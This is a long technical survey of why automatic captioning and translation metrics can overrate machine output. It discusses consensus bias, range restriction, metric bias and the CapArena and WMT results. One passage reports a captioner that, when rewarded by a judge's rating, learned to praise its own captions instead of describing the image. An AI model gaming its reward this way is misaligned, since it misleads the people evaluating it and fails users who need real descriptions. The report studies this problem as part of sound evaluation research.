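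The argument doesn't show that common descriptions are worse, either. They may be good, since many mistakes and odd choices of emphasis are peculiar to one writer. The argument shows only that a high-scoring caption exists, and a weak captioning system may not produce it. The gap between machine and human scores depends on how unevenly people's descriptions are spread. If A, B and C were equally likely, the machine and the people would both score one third.

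The inequality would hold even for a perfect measure of quality, because the best possible caption is at least as good as the average human one. But a similarity measure ranks the most typical caption first, where a perfect measure would rank the best one first. Vedantam and colleagues deliberately chose typicality for CIDEr to avoid arbitrary decisions about how much content, grammar and salience should each count.

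### A program that only copied captions

An early experiment showed how well typical captions can score. In *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning*, Devlin, Gupta and colleagues (2015) built a program that reused human captions. For each new image, it found the most similar images in COCO's training set, usually 50 to 200, and pooled their human captions. It then chose the caption most similar to the others in the pool, ignoring outliers. This amounts to estimating S(c) from similar pictures and choosing the caption with the highest value.

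| | CIDEr, 5 references | CIDEr, 40 references | BLEU-4, 5 references | METEOR, 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied captions | 88.6 | 91.6 | 27.9 | 23.7 |
| Human captions | 85.4 | 91.0 | 21.7 | 25.2 |

The copied captions scored higher than the human ones on CIDEr and BLEU-4, though not on METEOR. But when people compared the two on a separate set of images, they judged the copied caption better only 6.3 per cent of the time and equal 20.2 per cent of the time. Clumsy machine wording can't explain this result, because the program only copied captions that people had written for other images.

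Devlin and colleagues describe choosing how much detail to include as a trade-off between risk and reward. "A red car" is better than "a car" if the car is red, but much worse if it is blue. When the similar images vary, a general caption is the safest choice.

### Details that few people mention

The fire hydrant picture from THumB shows the same effect in a single caption. The human caption, which mentions the rainbow, scored 120.5 on CIDEr, while one of the plainer machine captions scored 205.2.

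CIDEr may give good human captions low scores because it gives large weights to rare words like "rainbow", which lower a caption's score when the reference lacks them. Suppose a caption's vector has length 1 and its cosine with a reference is 0.60. Adding an accurate word with weight 0.75 that the reference lacks makes the vector √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 long, which lowers the cosine by a fifth, to 0.60 ÷ 1.25 = 0.48. The CIDEr-D variant also penalises the extra length, so a 14-word caption keeps only 71 per cent of its score against a nine-word reference.

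If a reference does mention the rainbow, the same large weight raises the score. So a detail's average effect on the score depends on how many people mention it, not on how much it matters to someone who can't see the picture. Kasai and colleagues argue that unusual details are often the most important because they are unusual.

SPICE has the same problem. In the earlier example, where four of a candidate's six propositions match a pool of 20, the score is 8 ÷ 26, or 0.31. Adding a seventh proposition that is true but absent from the pool lowers the score to 8 ÷ 27, or 0.30. *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) criticizes SPICE for this, arguing that it encourages "safe" generic captions.

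The hydrant scores depend on word choice as well as detail. The other machine caption lost 66 points by using "spewing" instead of "spraying", and the human caption scored only 19 points lower than that caption. This one example therefore can't show how much of the human caption's low score comes from mentioning the rainbow and how much comes from its other word choices.

### Machine captions are more alike than human ones

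The consensus effect favours machines only if they write typical captions, and there is good evidence that many do. *Speaking the Same Language* (2017) shows a standard captioning model giving four different images the same generic caption. *Describing like humans* (2019) shows a model repeating common phrases when it writes several captions for one image, whereas different people mention different things.

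Different systems also produce the same caption. For one of THumB's tennis pictures, three of the four systems wrote "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court", and the fourth differed only in spelling "racquet". The human caption described the player's excitement and the watching crowd. For a picture of a boy wearing a tie but no shirt, three systems described a shirt. Kasai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is.

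Chan, Myers and colleagues (2022), in *What's in a Caption?*, looked for the cause in the datasets. They scored held-out human captions on COCO and three video datasets, and leading systems scored higher on every dataset except VATEX. The human captions' BLEU-4 scores fell as the references became more varied in meaning. Chan and colleagues suggest that systems avoid this drop by learning one common kind of description and ignoring the rest. In support, they cite two teams whose video captioning systems got higher n-gram scores after training on fewer captions per video.

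The common kind of description is also easy to learn. By one estimate, a ten-word COCO caption involves only about 3.5 real choices, because in that dataset the preceding words usually determine the next one.

VATEX doesn't fit this explanation neatly. Its captions are relatively varied, yet the system didn't clearly outscore people. This may be because the captions are longer and more complex, so systems were still too weak to produce the typical one reliably.

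Some newer captioners show the same tendency. *Image Embedding Sampling Method for Diverse Captioning* (2025) reports that captions from BLIP, a widely used model, are less diverse than human captions and often lack fine detail. But the captioner in *CaptionSmiths* (2025) has adjustable settings for length, descriptiveness and uniqueness, and its vocabulary is much more varied than that of the systems it was compared with. The consensus effect should therefore be weaker for captioners built to vary their descriptions.

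Measuring diversity directly does not solve the problem. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of captioning, describes measures such as the number of different words a system uses and the share of its captions that are new. These measures do not assess whether a caption is grammatical or fits the image.

### Training captioners on the score

Many developers train captioners to raise a metric's score, which strengthens the consensus effect. Self-critical sequence training, published in 2017, made this popular. The captioner generates two captions for an image, one by choosing words at random according to their probabilities and one by always choosing the most probable word. CIDEr scores both, and training then makes the random caption more likely if it scored higher than the other and less likely if it scored lower.

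In the example with three descriptions, a captioner that imitates people perfectly scores 0.38 on average. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from C to A during training raises the average by 0.03. Always writing A gives the highest average, so the training removes the less common descriptions even if they are the best ones.

Developers now also train captioners with other rewards, and some of their experiments measure how much a rewarded score can differ from caption quality. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models of three sizes to write long captions, with ROUGE-L as the reward for one version of each model. The references were either PixMoCap captions, which people dictated and a language model tidied up, or DenseFusion captions, which GPT-4V wrote. GPT-4.1, as judge, then compared each trained model's captions with the original model's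 on 500 new images.

| Model size (parameters) | References | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | PixMoCap | 23.2 | 24.7 | 59.6% |
| 7 billion | DenseFusion | 27.3 | 28.9 | 58.4% |
| 3 billion | PixMoCap | 21.8 | 24.3 | 54.0% |
| 3 billion | DenseFusion | 25.7 | 28.7 | 50.8% |
| 2 billion | PixMoCap | 22.1 | 24.0 | 52.2% |
| 2 billion | DenseFusion | 27.0 | 28.1 | 40.8% |

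ROUGE-L rose in all six cases. The judge clearly preferred the trained model in only two, both with the largest model, and clearly preferred the original in one. The other three win rates are so close to 50 per cent that they could be chance. The largest rise in ROUGE-L, 3 points, brought almost no change in the judge's preference.

RubiCap calculates its own reward from a rubric written for each image. Five vision-language models describe the image, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then lists the important points that most of the descriptions include but the captioner missed or got wrong. The reward is the weighted share of these points that a new caption gets right. Training with this reward on PixMoCap images produced win rates of 70.8, 68.6 and 61.6 per cent, from the largest model to the smallest. Each is higher than the win rate for the same size of model trained with ROUGE-L as the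 reward, but the captions' ROUGE-L scores are lower. Choosing between the two training methods by ROUGE-L would therefore pick the less preferred captions at every model size.

These win rates come from a model judge, so they are only indirect evidence of human preference. Huang and colleagues also ran a human study, in which annotators chose the largest rubric-trained model's captions in 70 per cent of comparisons with four other sources. But none of those sources was a model trained on ROUGE-L.

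The rubrics also include a detail only if it appears in the output of at least three of the five models. This consensus seems to help, since rubrics from five models produced a win rate of 67.6 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for rubrics from one. Requiring agreement filters out one model's mistakes, but it would also filter out a correct detail, such as a rainbow, that appears in only one model's output.

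Rewarding a captioner with a judge's overall rating avoids relying on word matches, but the captioner can exploit that rating too. When Huang and colleagues rewarded the 3-billion-parameter model with a judge's rating from 0 to 10, it learned to praise its own captions instead of describing the image, with sentences like "This image description is absolutely correct and complete." Its win rate fell to 7.8 per cent. Its ROUGE-L score also fell, from 21.8 to 7.3, so even a crude metric can expose a failure if it isn't used as the reward.

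*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a judge's overall rating. As training progressed, the rating rose and the captions contained fewer false statements, but they also became much shorter and left out more facts. On a separate benchmark of visual details, the model's average score fell from 69.5 to 67.9 when the judge had a reference, and to 65.8 when it didn't.

Other rewards also have problems. *CCCaption* (2026) describes captioners rewarded based on whether another model can answer questions using only the caption. It reports that reinforcement learning of captions has led to wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), which replaces CIDEr with a model of human preferences, warns that captioners can raise such a reward with overlong or repetitive captions.

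### Would more references help?

More references make it more likely that at least one mentions the same unusual detail as the caption being scored. Whether this helps human captions depends on how a metric combines its references. CIDEr averages the caption's similarity to each reference, while many other metrics use the best match. The table shows both methods for the example with descriptions A, B and C.

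| References | Method | Machine that always writes A | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Average | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Best match | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 40 | Average | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 40 | Best match | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adding references makes averaged scores less noisy but doesn't change the expected gap. If the metric uses only the best match instead, the gap disappears, but A, B and C all score the same. People can then at best tie with this machine, even if B and C are better captions.

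Real systems make mistakes, so people can still outscore them, as they did on SPICE with 40 references in 2015. In Devlin and colleagues' results, the copied captions' CIDEr lead over people fell from 3.2 points with five references to 0.6 with 40, but their BLEU-4 lead grew slightly, from 6.2 to 7.1. COCO has 40 references for only some of its test images, so part of these changes may come from the choice of images.

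More references do improve metrics in other ways. In Kasai and colleagues' translation tests, adding references substantially raised reference-based metrics' correlations with human ratings. With only one reference, none of those metrics did as well as COMET-QE, which uses no references. The kind of reference matters too. Earlier research had found that paraphrased references improve agreement with human ratings, and one of the English-to-German references in these tests was a deliberate paraphrase of the other human translations.

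### Would comparing the caption with the image help?

An image-based metric can give credit for the rainbow even if no reference mentions it. The cleanest test compares RefCLIPScore with a version that uses only CLIP's text vectors. For captions that people rated equally, the text-only version favoured machine captions by 0.24 standard deviations. Including the image reduced this bias to 0.09. CIDEr's bias was 0.43, so comparing meanings instead of words may remove part of the problem, and using the image removes most of the rest.

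The improvement comes from recall. Adding the image raised the metric's correlation with THumB's recall ratings from 0.11 to 0.26, but lowered its correlation with the precision ratings by 0.06. Kasai and colleagues considered another explanation for the text-only version's poor result on recall: it uses the best match among the references, so a caption can score well by matching a reference that leaves out a lot. But RefCLIPScore also uses the best match, so this can't explain the whole difference.

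Machines can also outscore people on an image-based metric. When *CaptionSmiths* set its captioner to be very descriptive, the machine captions scored higher on CLIPScore than COCO's human captions. The scores alone can't show whether the machine captions were better or CLIPScore favours a descriptive style.

References are still useful for finding omissions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, a model judge lists the differences between a candidate caption and a reference, then checks each one against the image. A correct detail that the reference lacks doesn't count as an error, and a detail that only the reference mentions can reveal an omission. For the same captioner, the judge found 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 false statements per caption with references, compared with 0.44 and 0.97 without them. Some of the additional errors may not be real, but three experts who checked about 300 of the judge's labels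 found 87 per cent of them correct.

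## Why can agreement with human judgement fall as models improve?

The consensus effect is a flaw in how reference-based metrics score captions. But a metric's agreement with people can also fall without this flaw, because better systems write captions that are closer in quality, and small differences are harder to detect than large ones.

The two causes can produce the same drop in correlation but have different consequences. A metric loses resolution when differences in quality become too small for it to detect. Its scores are still right on average, so scoring more captions will eventually show which system is better. If the metric consistently gives the worse system higher scores, it has lost validity, and scoring more captions makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

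### A narrower range of quality

Suppose a metric's score rises linearly with caption quality, plus random error. In one set of captions, differences in quality alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.8, and random error alone would give them one of 0.6. The total standard deviation is √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.8 ÷ 1 = 0.8.

If captioning systems then improve until quality varies only 0.3 times as much, the part of the score that reflects quality shrinks from 0.8 to 0.24, but the random error stays at 0.6. The correlation falls to 0.24 ÷ √(0.24² + 0.6²) = 0.37, even though the metric is as accurate on each caption as before.

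Statisticians call this range restriction. If r is the original correlation and u is the new spread of quality divided by the old one, the new correlation is

r′ = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

| Spread of quality compared with the original (u) | Correlation, if originally 0.8 | Correlation, if originally 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
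| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The formula assumes that the straight line's slope and the size of the random errors are the same for good captions as for bad ones. If a metric's scores level off near the top, its correlation will fall further than the formula predicts, and the extra fall reflects a real weakness in the metric. The formula also can't turn a positive correlation negative, so a reliably negative correlation needs another explanation.

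It also assumes that researchers know each caption's true quality, but they have only human ratings, which contain errors too. Suppose the ratings initially have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality, and their errors are unrelated to the metric's. The observed correlation between metric and ratings then starts at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. When the spread of quality shrinks to 0.3 times its original size, the ratings' correlation with quality falls to 0.53, and the correlation between metric and ratings falls to 0.37 × 0.53 = 0.20. Much of this loss comes from the ratings, but in a table of metric correlations, all of it would appear to come from the metric.

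### How much of tau comes from the worst captions

The formula above applies to Pearson correlation. For Kendall's tau, Zhang and colleagues derived an exact split that needs no assumptions about straight lines or errors. They separate the captions with the lowest human score from all the others. Two captions with the lowest score are tied, so that pair doesn't count. Every pair that does count either compares a lowest-rated caption with a better one, which tests detection, or compares two of the better captions, which tests ranking. The result is

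tau = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × (tau among the better captions)

The AUC here treats the lowest-rated captions as bad and all the others as good. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on how the human ratings are distributed, not on the metric. If p is the share of captions with the lowest score and m is the number of score levels, all of them in use,

w₁ = 2m ÷ (m − 1) × p(1 − p)

w₂ = m(m − 2) ÷ (m − 1)² × (1 − p)²

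For example, 100 captions might be rated on five levels, with 25 at the lowest. The formula uses the version of tau called tau-c, which here is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by 4,000, the largest possible difference for 100 captions on five levels.

Pairing each of the 25 worst captions with each of the 75 better ones gives 1,875 detection pairs. With an AUC of 0.96, the metric orders 1,800 of these correctly and 75 incorrectly, which contributes 1,725 ÷ 4,000 = 0.431 to tau. If the metric's tau among the 75 better captions is 0.35, ranking them contributes another 0.527 × 0.35 = 0.185. The total is about 0.62, of which 70 per cent comes from detection. Removing the 25 worst captions would lower tau from about 0.62 to 0.35.

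The table shows the same metric on sets with different shares of lowest-rated captions.

| Share with the lowest score | Tau | Part due to detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.66 | 88% |
| 25% | 0.62 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 44% |
| 5% | 0.41 | 27% |
| None | 0.35 | 0% |

A captioning system that rarely produces a hopeless caption would therefore lower the tau of every metric, including the good ones.

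Zhang and colleagues' results on real datasets are close to the example. The table shows the metric with the highest tau on each dataset, with tau multiplied by 100. The top metric on Polaris, Spica and Nebula was a model judge given the reference captions. On the two older sets, it was Rigel, a model judge with further training on human ratings. The last column gives the range for all the metrics they ranked except text-matching metrics such as BLEU and SPICE.

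| Test set | Best tau | Part due to detection | AUC of the best metric | Tau above the lowest score, all metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 60.5 | 70% | 0.967 | 20 to 33 |
| Spica | 63.1 | 73% | 0.974 | 17 to 34 |
| Nebula | 55.9 | 68% | 0.984 | 17 to 33 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 59.9 | 86% | 0.895 | 42 to 53 |
| Composite | 66.3 | 61% | 0.900 | 43 to 53 |

On the three newer sets, detecting the lowest-rated captions is so easy that the metrics barely differ, with AUCs all between about 0.96 and 0.98. Comparing CLIP's text vectors for the candidate and its closest reference, without using the image, separated most of the lowest-rated captions in Polaris and Spica from the rest, with an AUC of 0.98. Metrics differ much more in how well they rank the remaining captions, but only about half of that difference appears in the overall tau. In the example, a metric whose tau on the better captions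 was 10 points lower would have an overall tau only about 5 points lower.

Removing the worst captions can also change which metric looks better. On all three newer sets, CLIPScore has a higher tau than BLEU-1 over all captions but a lower tau when the lowest-rated captions are excluded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CLIPScore is good at recognising captions that match the image but captures little about how complete or well worded a matching caption is. Reference captions provide some of that information, and RefCLIPScore, which uses them, closes most or all of the gap with BLEU-1.

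The low values above the lowest score are partly due to raters disagreeing about acceptable captions, which limits how high even a good metric can score. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the average of a caption's other ratings predicts one person's rating. Above the lowest score, its tau was only 31 on Polaris and 30 on Spica. Still, 22 of the 31 metrics tested on Polaris were significantly below this human level, so most have room to improve.

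The split shows how much of a metric's tau would remain if the worst captions were removed from these sets, but not how the metric would score captions that are better than any in the sets.

### Random error and bias

Averaging a system's scores over many captions reduces random error but not bias, so the two affect rankings differently.

Suppose a metric's scores run from 0 to 1, and its random error on each caption has a standard deviation of 0.15. System X's captions deserve an average score 0.01 higher than system Y's. The table shows how often the metric would rank Y first, with and without a bias that adds 0.02 to all of Y's scores.

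| Captions per system | Wrong without bias | Wrong with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 93% |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.1% | More than 99.9% |

A larger test solves the problem if the metric is unbiased and only lacks resolution, but with this bias, a larger test makes the wrong result almost certain. The same bias would be harmless if X were better by 0.10, because the metric would rank X first nearly every time with just 100 captions. An existing bias may therefore not matter until systems become close in quality.

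The same applies to the model Kasai and colleagues used to measure how much metrics overrate machines. In their model, a machine's captions outscore human ones when the bias towards machines, β₀, exceeds β₁ times the difference in human ratings. As that difference shrinks, a smaller bias is enough to put the machine first.

Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, measured this kind of bias in machine translation. They studied XCOMET, the metric that agreed best with human judgement in a 2023 competition, on 15 systems translating Chinese into English. Experts had rated each translation by marking its errors, on a scale where zero is best and worse translations get more negative ratings. For each system, the researchers estimated the average human rating that matched a given XCOMET score. A score of 0.7 corresponded to −5.2 for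 the best system but −10.2 for the worst.

The team then used a single curve to convert every system's scores into predicted ratings, and compared these with the human ratings. The predicted rating was 0.82 too low for the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, and 0.49 too low for the second best, a version of GPT-4. People had rated the two only 0.2 apart, so the difference between the errors was enough to swap their order. The predicted rating for the lowest-rated system was 2.0 too high, but that system rose only from 15th to 12th because most of the others were far ahead.

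Some of this pattern would appear even without bias. When a metric contains random error, converting its scores into expected ratings pulls all systems towards the average, so good systems look underrated and bad ones overrated. But this alone wouldn't reverse the order of the top two, which suggests that XCOMET's bias differs between them. With a gap this small, chance may also contribute.

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) estimated how many of the ranking mistakes made by automatic metrics come from bias. They used 1,324 pairs of translation systems from competitions between 2016 and 2019, and simulated repeated evaluations by resampling the data. A mistake counted as bias if the metric would still pick the wrong system given unlimited translations to score. BLEU disagreed with the human ranking on 14.1 per cent of pairs, and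 bias accounted for 12.7 percentage points of that. For BERTScore, bias accounted for 8.6 of 10.2 points. On a smaller set of 17 summarisation systems, nearly all of ROUGE's 29.6 per cent error rate was bias.

Human evaluation is unbiased by definition in this study, but it is more affected by random error than metrics are. According to the simulation, two human evaluations of the same size would disagree about which translation system is better in 6.5 per cent of pairs. When two systems are very close, or when there are few human judgements, a slightly biased metric with little random error can identify the better system more often than human evaluation does. Wei and Jia mention a 2020 competition in which most metrics ranked two systems in the opposite order to the human evaluation, and a second round of human evaluation produced the same order as the metrics.

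That advantage holds only if the metric's bias is small for both systems being compared. It is therefore more likely to help when comparing two versions of one captioning system than when comparing a machine with a person, where CIDEr's bias is large.

### The dispute over the best translation systems

Machine translation has the most direct evidence on what happens to metrics as systems improve. WMT, an annual conference, runs competitions in which people rate the output of many systems, and researchers then test metrics against those ratings. In *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) compared metrics with human ratings of 233 systems in 18 language pairs, then removed the worst systems step by step and recalculated the correlations.

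For English to German, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 0.969 across all 22 systems, but below 0.5 for the best ten and negative for the best six and the best four. Correlations fell similarly in seven of the 18 language pairs. The team concluded that BLEU was no longer reliable for judging the best systems.

However, several language pairs showed no such decline, and for English to Chinese the correlations rose as weaker systems were removed. The decline was also smaller for BERTr, which uses a language model to compare word meanings, than for the other metrics, and a few reference-free metrics correlated better with human judgement on the top systems than on the full set.

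Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, argued that small samples explain part of the result. A correlation based on four systems is extremely unstable. If a metric were unrelated to quality, and the metric and human scores were both normally distributed, a correlation of −0.9 across four systems would be as likely as one of 0.

Mathur and colleagues kept the sample size constant by calculating correlations for groups of four or eight neighbouring systems, moving from the worst to the best. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human judgement was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for those ranked first to fourth. Across the language pairs, they found no consistent relation between the correlation and the quality of the group. The correlation fell in only two of the four language pairs with systems close to human translators, and it also fell for English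 to Kazakh, where the best systems were far below human quality.

Outliers were the other part of their explanation. One or two very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves, because almost any metric ranks them last. Mathur and colleagues removed systems whose human scores were unusually far from the median and recalculated the correlations. YiSi-1 compares a translation's meaning with that of a reference, and YiSi-2 compares it with that of the source text.

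| Languages | Metric | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian to English | BLEU | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from two bad systems out of 22. For the other 20, its scores had no relation to the human ratings. The metric could not rank ordinary systems to begin with, so it didn't become less valid as systems improved. The Gujarati result shows the opposite effect, in which most metrics overrated one bad system and did well on the rest.

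This reply weakens the claim that metrics fail specifically on the best systems, but it doesn't show that metrics work on those systems. Mathur and colleagues say that the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as quality rises. They also cite Fomicheva and Specia (2019), who found the opposite for individual sentences, with metrics distinguishing better among good translations than among bad ones.

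In their comparison of 1,362 pairs of systems, people found no significant difference in quality in more than half of the cases where one system beat the other by a statistically significant margin of up to 3 BLEU points. The same was true in about a quarter of cases with margins of 3 to 5 points. Most papers at the time reported improvements of only 1 or 2 points.

The five metrics compared also made many of the same mistakes. More than half of each metric's errors were shared by all four others. Errors in the human ranking could cause some of this overlap, since all the metrics were judged against the same ranking, but a bias common to the metrics would have the same effect. Agreement among several metrics is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

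### Summaries in a narrow range

A similar dispute arose over metrics for summaries of news articles. Peyrard (2019) found that metrics that agree with each other over the full range of summaries disagree strongly about the highest-scoring ones. Peyrard compared the full range only with its top part, which is also narrower. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment but divided the range into three equal parts and tested each separately.

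On one dataset, TAC, BERTScore and ROUGE-2 (which counts shared pairs of words) agreed with a tau of 0.66 over the full range, but only 0.33 in the top third, 0.38 in the middle third and 0.24 in the bottom third. The other metrics showed the same general pattern. Agreement fell in every third, as range restriction predicts, but it did not consistently fall further in the top third. On the second dataset, which used CNN and Daily Mail articles, eight of the 15 pairs of metrics agreed least in the top third.

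These experiments compared metrics with each other rather than with human judgements, and sorted summaries by their metric scores. They support the argument about range, but they can't show whether any metric ranks good summaries correctly.

### More recent translation results

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) gives further evidence that a metric can agree well with people on whole systems but less well on individual texts. In that competition, large language models did well at ranking systems, while older reference-based metrics agreed better with people on individual segments. Large random errors in the language models' scores for each segment would produce this pattern if they averaged out and left little bias towards particular systems.

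*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose one, because that selection can raise a system's score more than its quality. A human ranking therefore replaces the automatic one.

The mix of systems can also determine which metric appears best. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) reports that WMT's tests give more weight to accurate meaning than to fluency. In the standard test, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL, which also leans towards accurate meaning, consistently beat a version of MetricX. When the researchers added artificial systems to balance the two qualities, MetricX ranked higher.

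### Lost resolution or lost validity in captioning?

Range restriction can't explain why most metrics ranked machine captions above human ones. In the 2015 COCO challenge, judges favoured the human captions by a wide margin, yet CIDEr and BLEU ranked Google's system above them. The metrics had lost validity for comparing machines with people, though they could still be useful for comparing machines with each other.

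A narrower spread of ratings can explain at most a small part of the drop in THumB, where CIDEr's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.23 when human captions were added to the machine ones. The human captions made up a fifth of the combined set. Even if they had all received the same rating, the variation among the machine captions would have kept the spread of ratings to at least 89 per cent of its original value. By the range restriction formula, that could lower the correlation only to about 0.30. The rest of the drop is consistent with the bias towards machine captions that Kasai and colleagues measured.

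Lost resolution is a more likely explanation for the results on PASCAL-50S, where metrics often failed to match human judges' choice between two correct human captions but rarely failed when one caption belonged to a different image. Such a metric could still be useful for comparing two groups of human writers if its scores were averaged over many captions and it had no bias towards either group's style.

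## Do metrics work on long captions that rival human ones?

The tests described so far mostly used captions of about ten words. Current vision-language models can write paragraphs about an image, and people rate the best of these as highly as careful human descriptions. CIDEr and CLIPScore lose most or all of their agreement with human ratings on such text, while some newer methods keep much of theirs.

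### When machine descriptions caught up with human ones

*CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 vision-language models with human writers. Five of the models were commercial, including GPT-4o, and nine were open. The photographs and human descriptions came from DOCCI, a dataset of everyday scenes with long, carefully written descriptions.

Annotators first scored each description from 1 to 5, but their scores were inconsistent because nearly every description covered the image's main content. Annotators then compared two descriptions of the same image and chose the better one or declared a tie. Their instructions were to judge accuracy and coverage of important content, penalise invented objects heavily, and give no credit for length. The annotators were graduate students in language processing, including four of the paper's authors. They made 6,522 judgements at an average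 of 142 seconds each, or about 257 hours in total.

To turn these judgements into a ranking, the team used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's wins 73 per cent of the time. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so it can rank two models that the platform rarely compared with each other. The platform chose the pairs whose results would reduce uncertainty most, so it compared models of similar strength more often.

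GPT-4o matched or surpassed the human writers. Most open models ranked well below the commercial ones, though InternVL2-26B did much better than its size would suggest. In some cases where GPT-4o won, the human writers had missed details. For example, GPT-4o's description of a yacht picture mentioned posters in the windows of a nearby building, which the human description left out. The models still made mistakes that a careful person would avoid. One read a clock showing about 1:07 as 1:53, and another attributed a second cat's paw to the cat in the foreground.

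In 2021, the THumB raters rated good human captions clearly above machine captions. CapArena used different images, writers and instructions, so the two studies' results can't be compared directly to measure progress. But CapArena provides machine captions that rival good human ones, along with thousands of human choices for testing metrics.

### How metrics did on CapArena

For each pair of captions, Cheng and colleagues checked whether a metric agreed with the annotator about which caption was better or whether they tied. For metrics that produce scores, they treated small differences as ties, which made ties about as common as in the human judgments. They then ranked the models using each metric's choices and compared that ranking with the human one using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

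The last column below is calculated from the published Kendall's tau values. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so METEOR's tau of 0.582 means it ranked 72 pairs in the same order as people did and 19 in the opposite order.

| Metric | Same choice as people | Easiest pairs | Closest pairs | Spearman, models | Model pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, with reference | 62.7% | 73.3% | 56.0% | 0.943 | 7 |
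| GPT-4o as judge, no reference | 62.8% | 74.0% | 55.7% | 0.930 | 9 |
| VDC-Score | 55.7% | 68.7% | 46.0% | 0.890 | 12 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 65.7% | 53.0% | 0.785 | 19 |
| Caption length | 58.5% | 67.2% | 52.1% | 0.710 | 19 |
| CAPTURE | 52.5% | 60.1% | 47.9% | 0.613 | 21 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 0.424 | 31 |
| Polos | 47.9% | 52.6% | 46.2% | 0.420 | 29 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 44.1% | 38.7% | 0.275 | 35 |
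| CIDEr | 38.4% | 37.8% | 38.7% | −0.279 | 55 |
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | 26.6% | 35.5% | −0.574 | 66 |
| A second person | 68.3% | 81.0% | 62.0% | – | – |

VDC-Score and CAPTURE were designed for long captions. VDC-Score turns the reference into questions and answers, and a language model checks them against the candidate. CAPTURE matches the objects, attributes and relationships in the two texts.

CLIPScore ranked the models in roughly the reverse of the human order. With 14 models, a correlation between about −0.54 and 0.54 could be chance. CLIPScore's correlation is just outside that range, but CIDEr's is inside it, so CIDEr's ranking has no detectable relation to the human one. CLIPScore also agreed with people least on the easiest pairs, such as GPT-4o against the much weaker LLaVA-1.5. A metric that only had trouble separating captions of similar quality would do best on those pairs. CLIPScore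 instead tends to give the weaker model's caption the higher score, so it has lost validity here.

Always choosing the longer caption matched people's choices more often than any metric in the table except the GPT-4o judge. Annotators were told to ignore length, and the better models may simply have written more, so this doesn't show that people prefer long captions. But METEOR, which put as many pairs in the wrong order as length did, may owe much of its success to length. It gives extra weight to recall, and a longer caption usually contains more of the reference's words.

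The tau values are consistent with a ranking of only the 14 models, excluding the human writers, whose descriptions served as references. The test therefore shows how metrics rank machine captions when the best of them rival human ones, but not whether metrics score human captions fairly.

Cheng and colleagues built an automatic benchmark from these results. GPT-4o compares a new model's captions for 600 images with those of three fixed models, which costs about $4. The benchmark's ranking of the 14 models has a Spearman correlation of 0.943 with the human ranking. The correlation may be somewhat lower for new models, since the team chose the judge using the same 14.

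### Why METEOR agrees on captions but misranks models

METEOR agreed with people on slightly more individual pairs than VDC-Score, but it put 19 pairs of models in the wrong order, compared with 12 for VDC-Score. This can happen because a ranking depends on which models a metric's mistakes favor as well as how many mistakes it makes.

A metric can match human preferences on more images than another metric does and still rank the wrong model first. Suppose people compare models X and Y on 100 images and prefer X on 55. One metric matches their preferences on 70 images, and its 30 errors favor each model 15 times, so X still wins on 55. Another metric matches them on 80 images, but all 20 errors favor Y, so X wins on only 35.

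Cheng and colleagues measured this bias by comparing each model's win rate according to a metric with its win rate according to people. The average difference was 8.2 percentage points for METEOR and 4.4 for the GPT-4o judge. GPT-4o still disagreed with people on more than a third of pairs, but more of its mistakes cancelled out.

### Close pairs are hard for people too

The team divided the pairs into four levels by how far apart the two models were in the ranking. Agreement between two people was 81 per cent at the easiest level, 65 at the next two and 62 at the hardest. Agreement between people and the GPT-4o judge with references was 73, 66, 56 and 56 per cent, from easiest to hardest.

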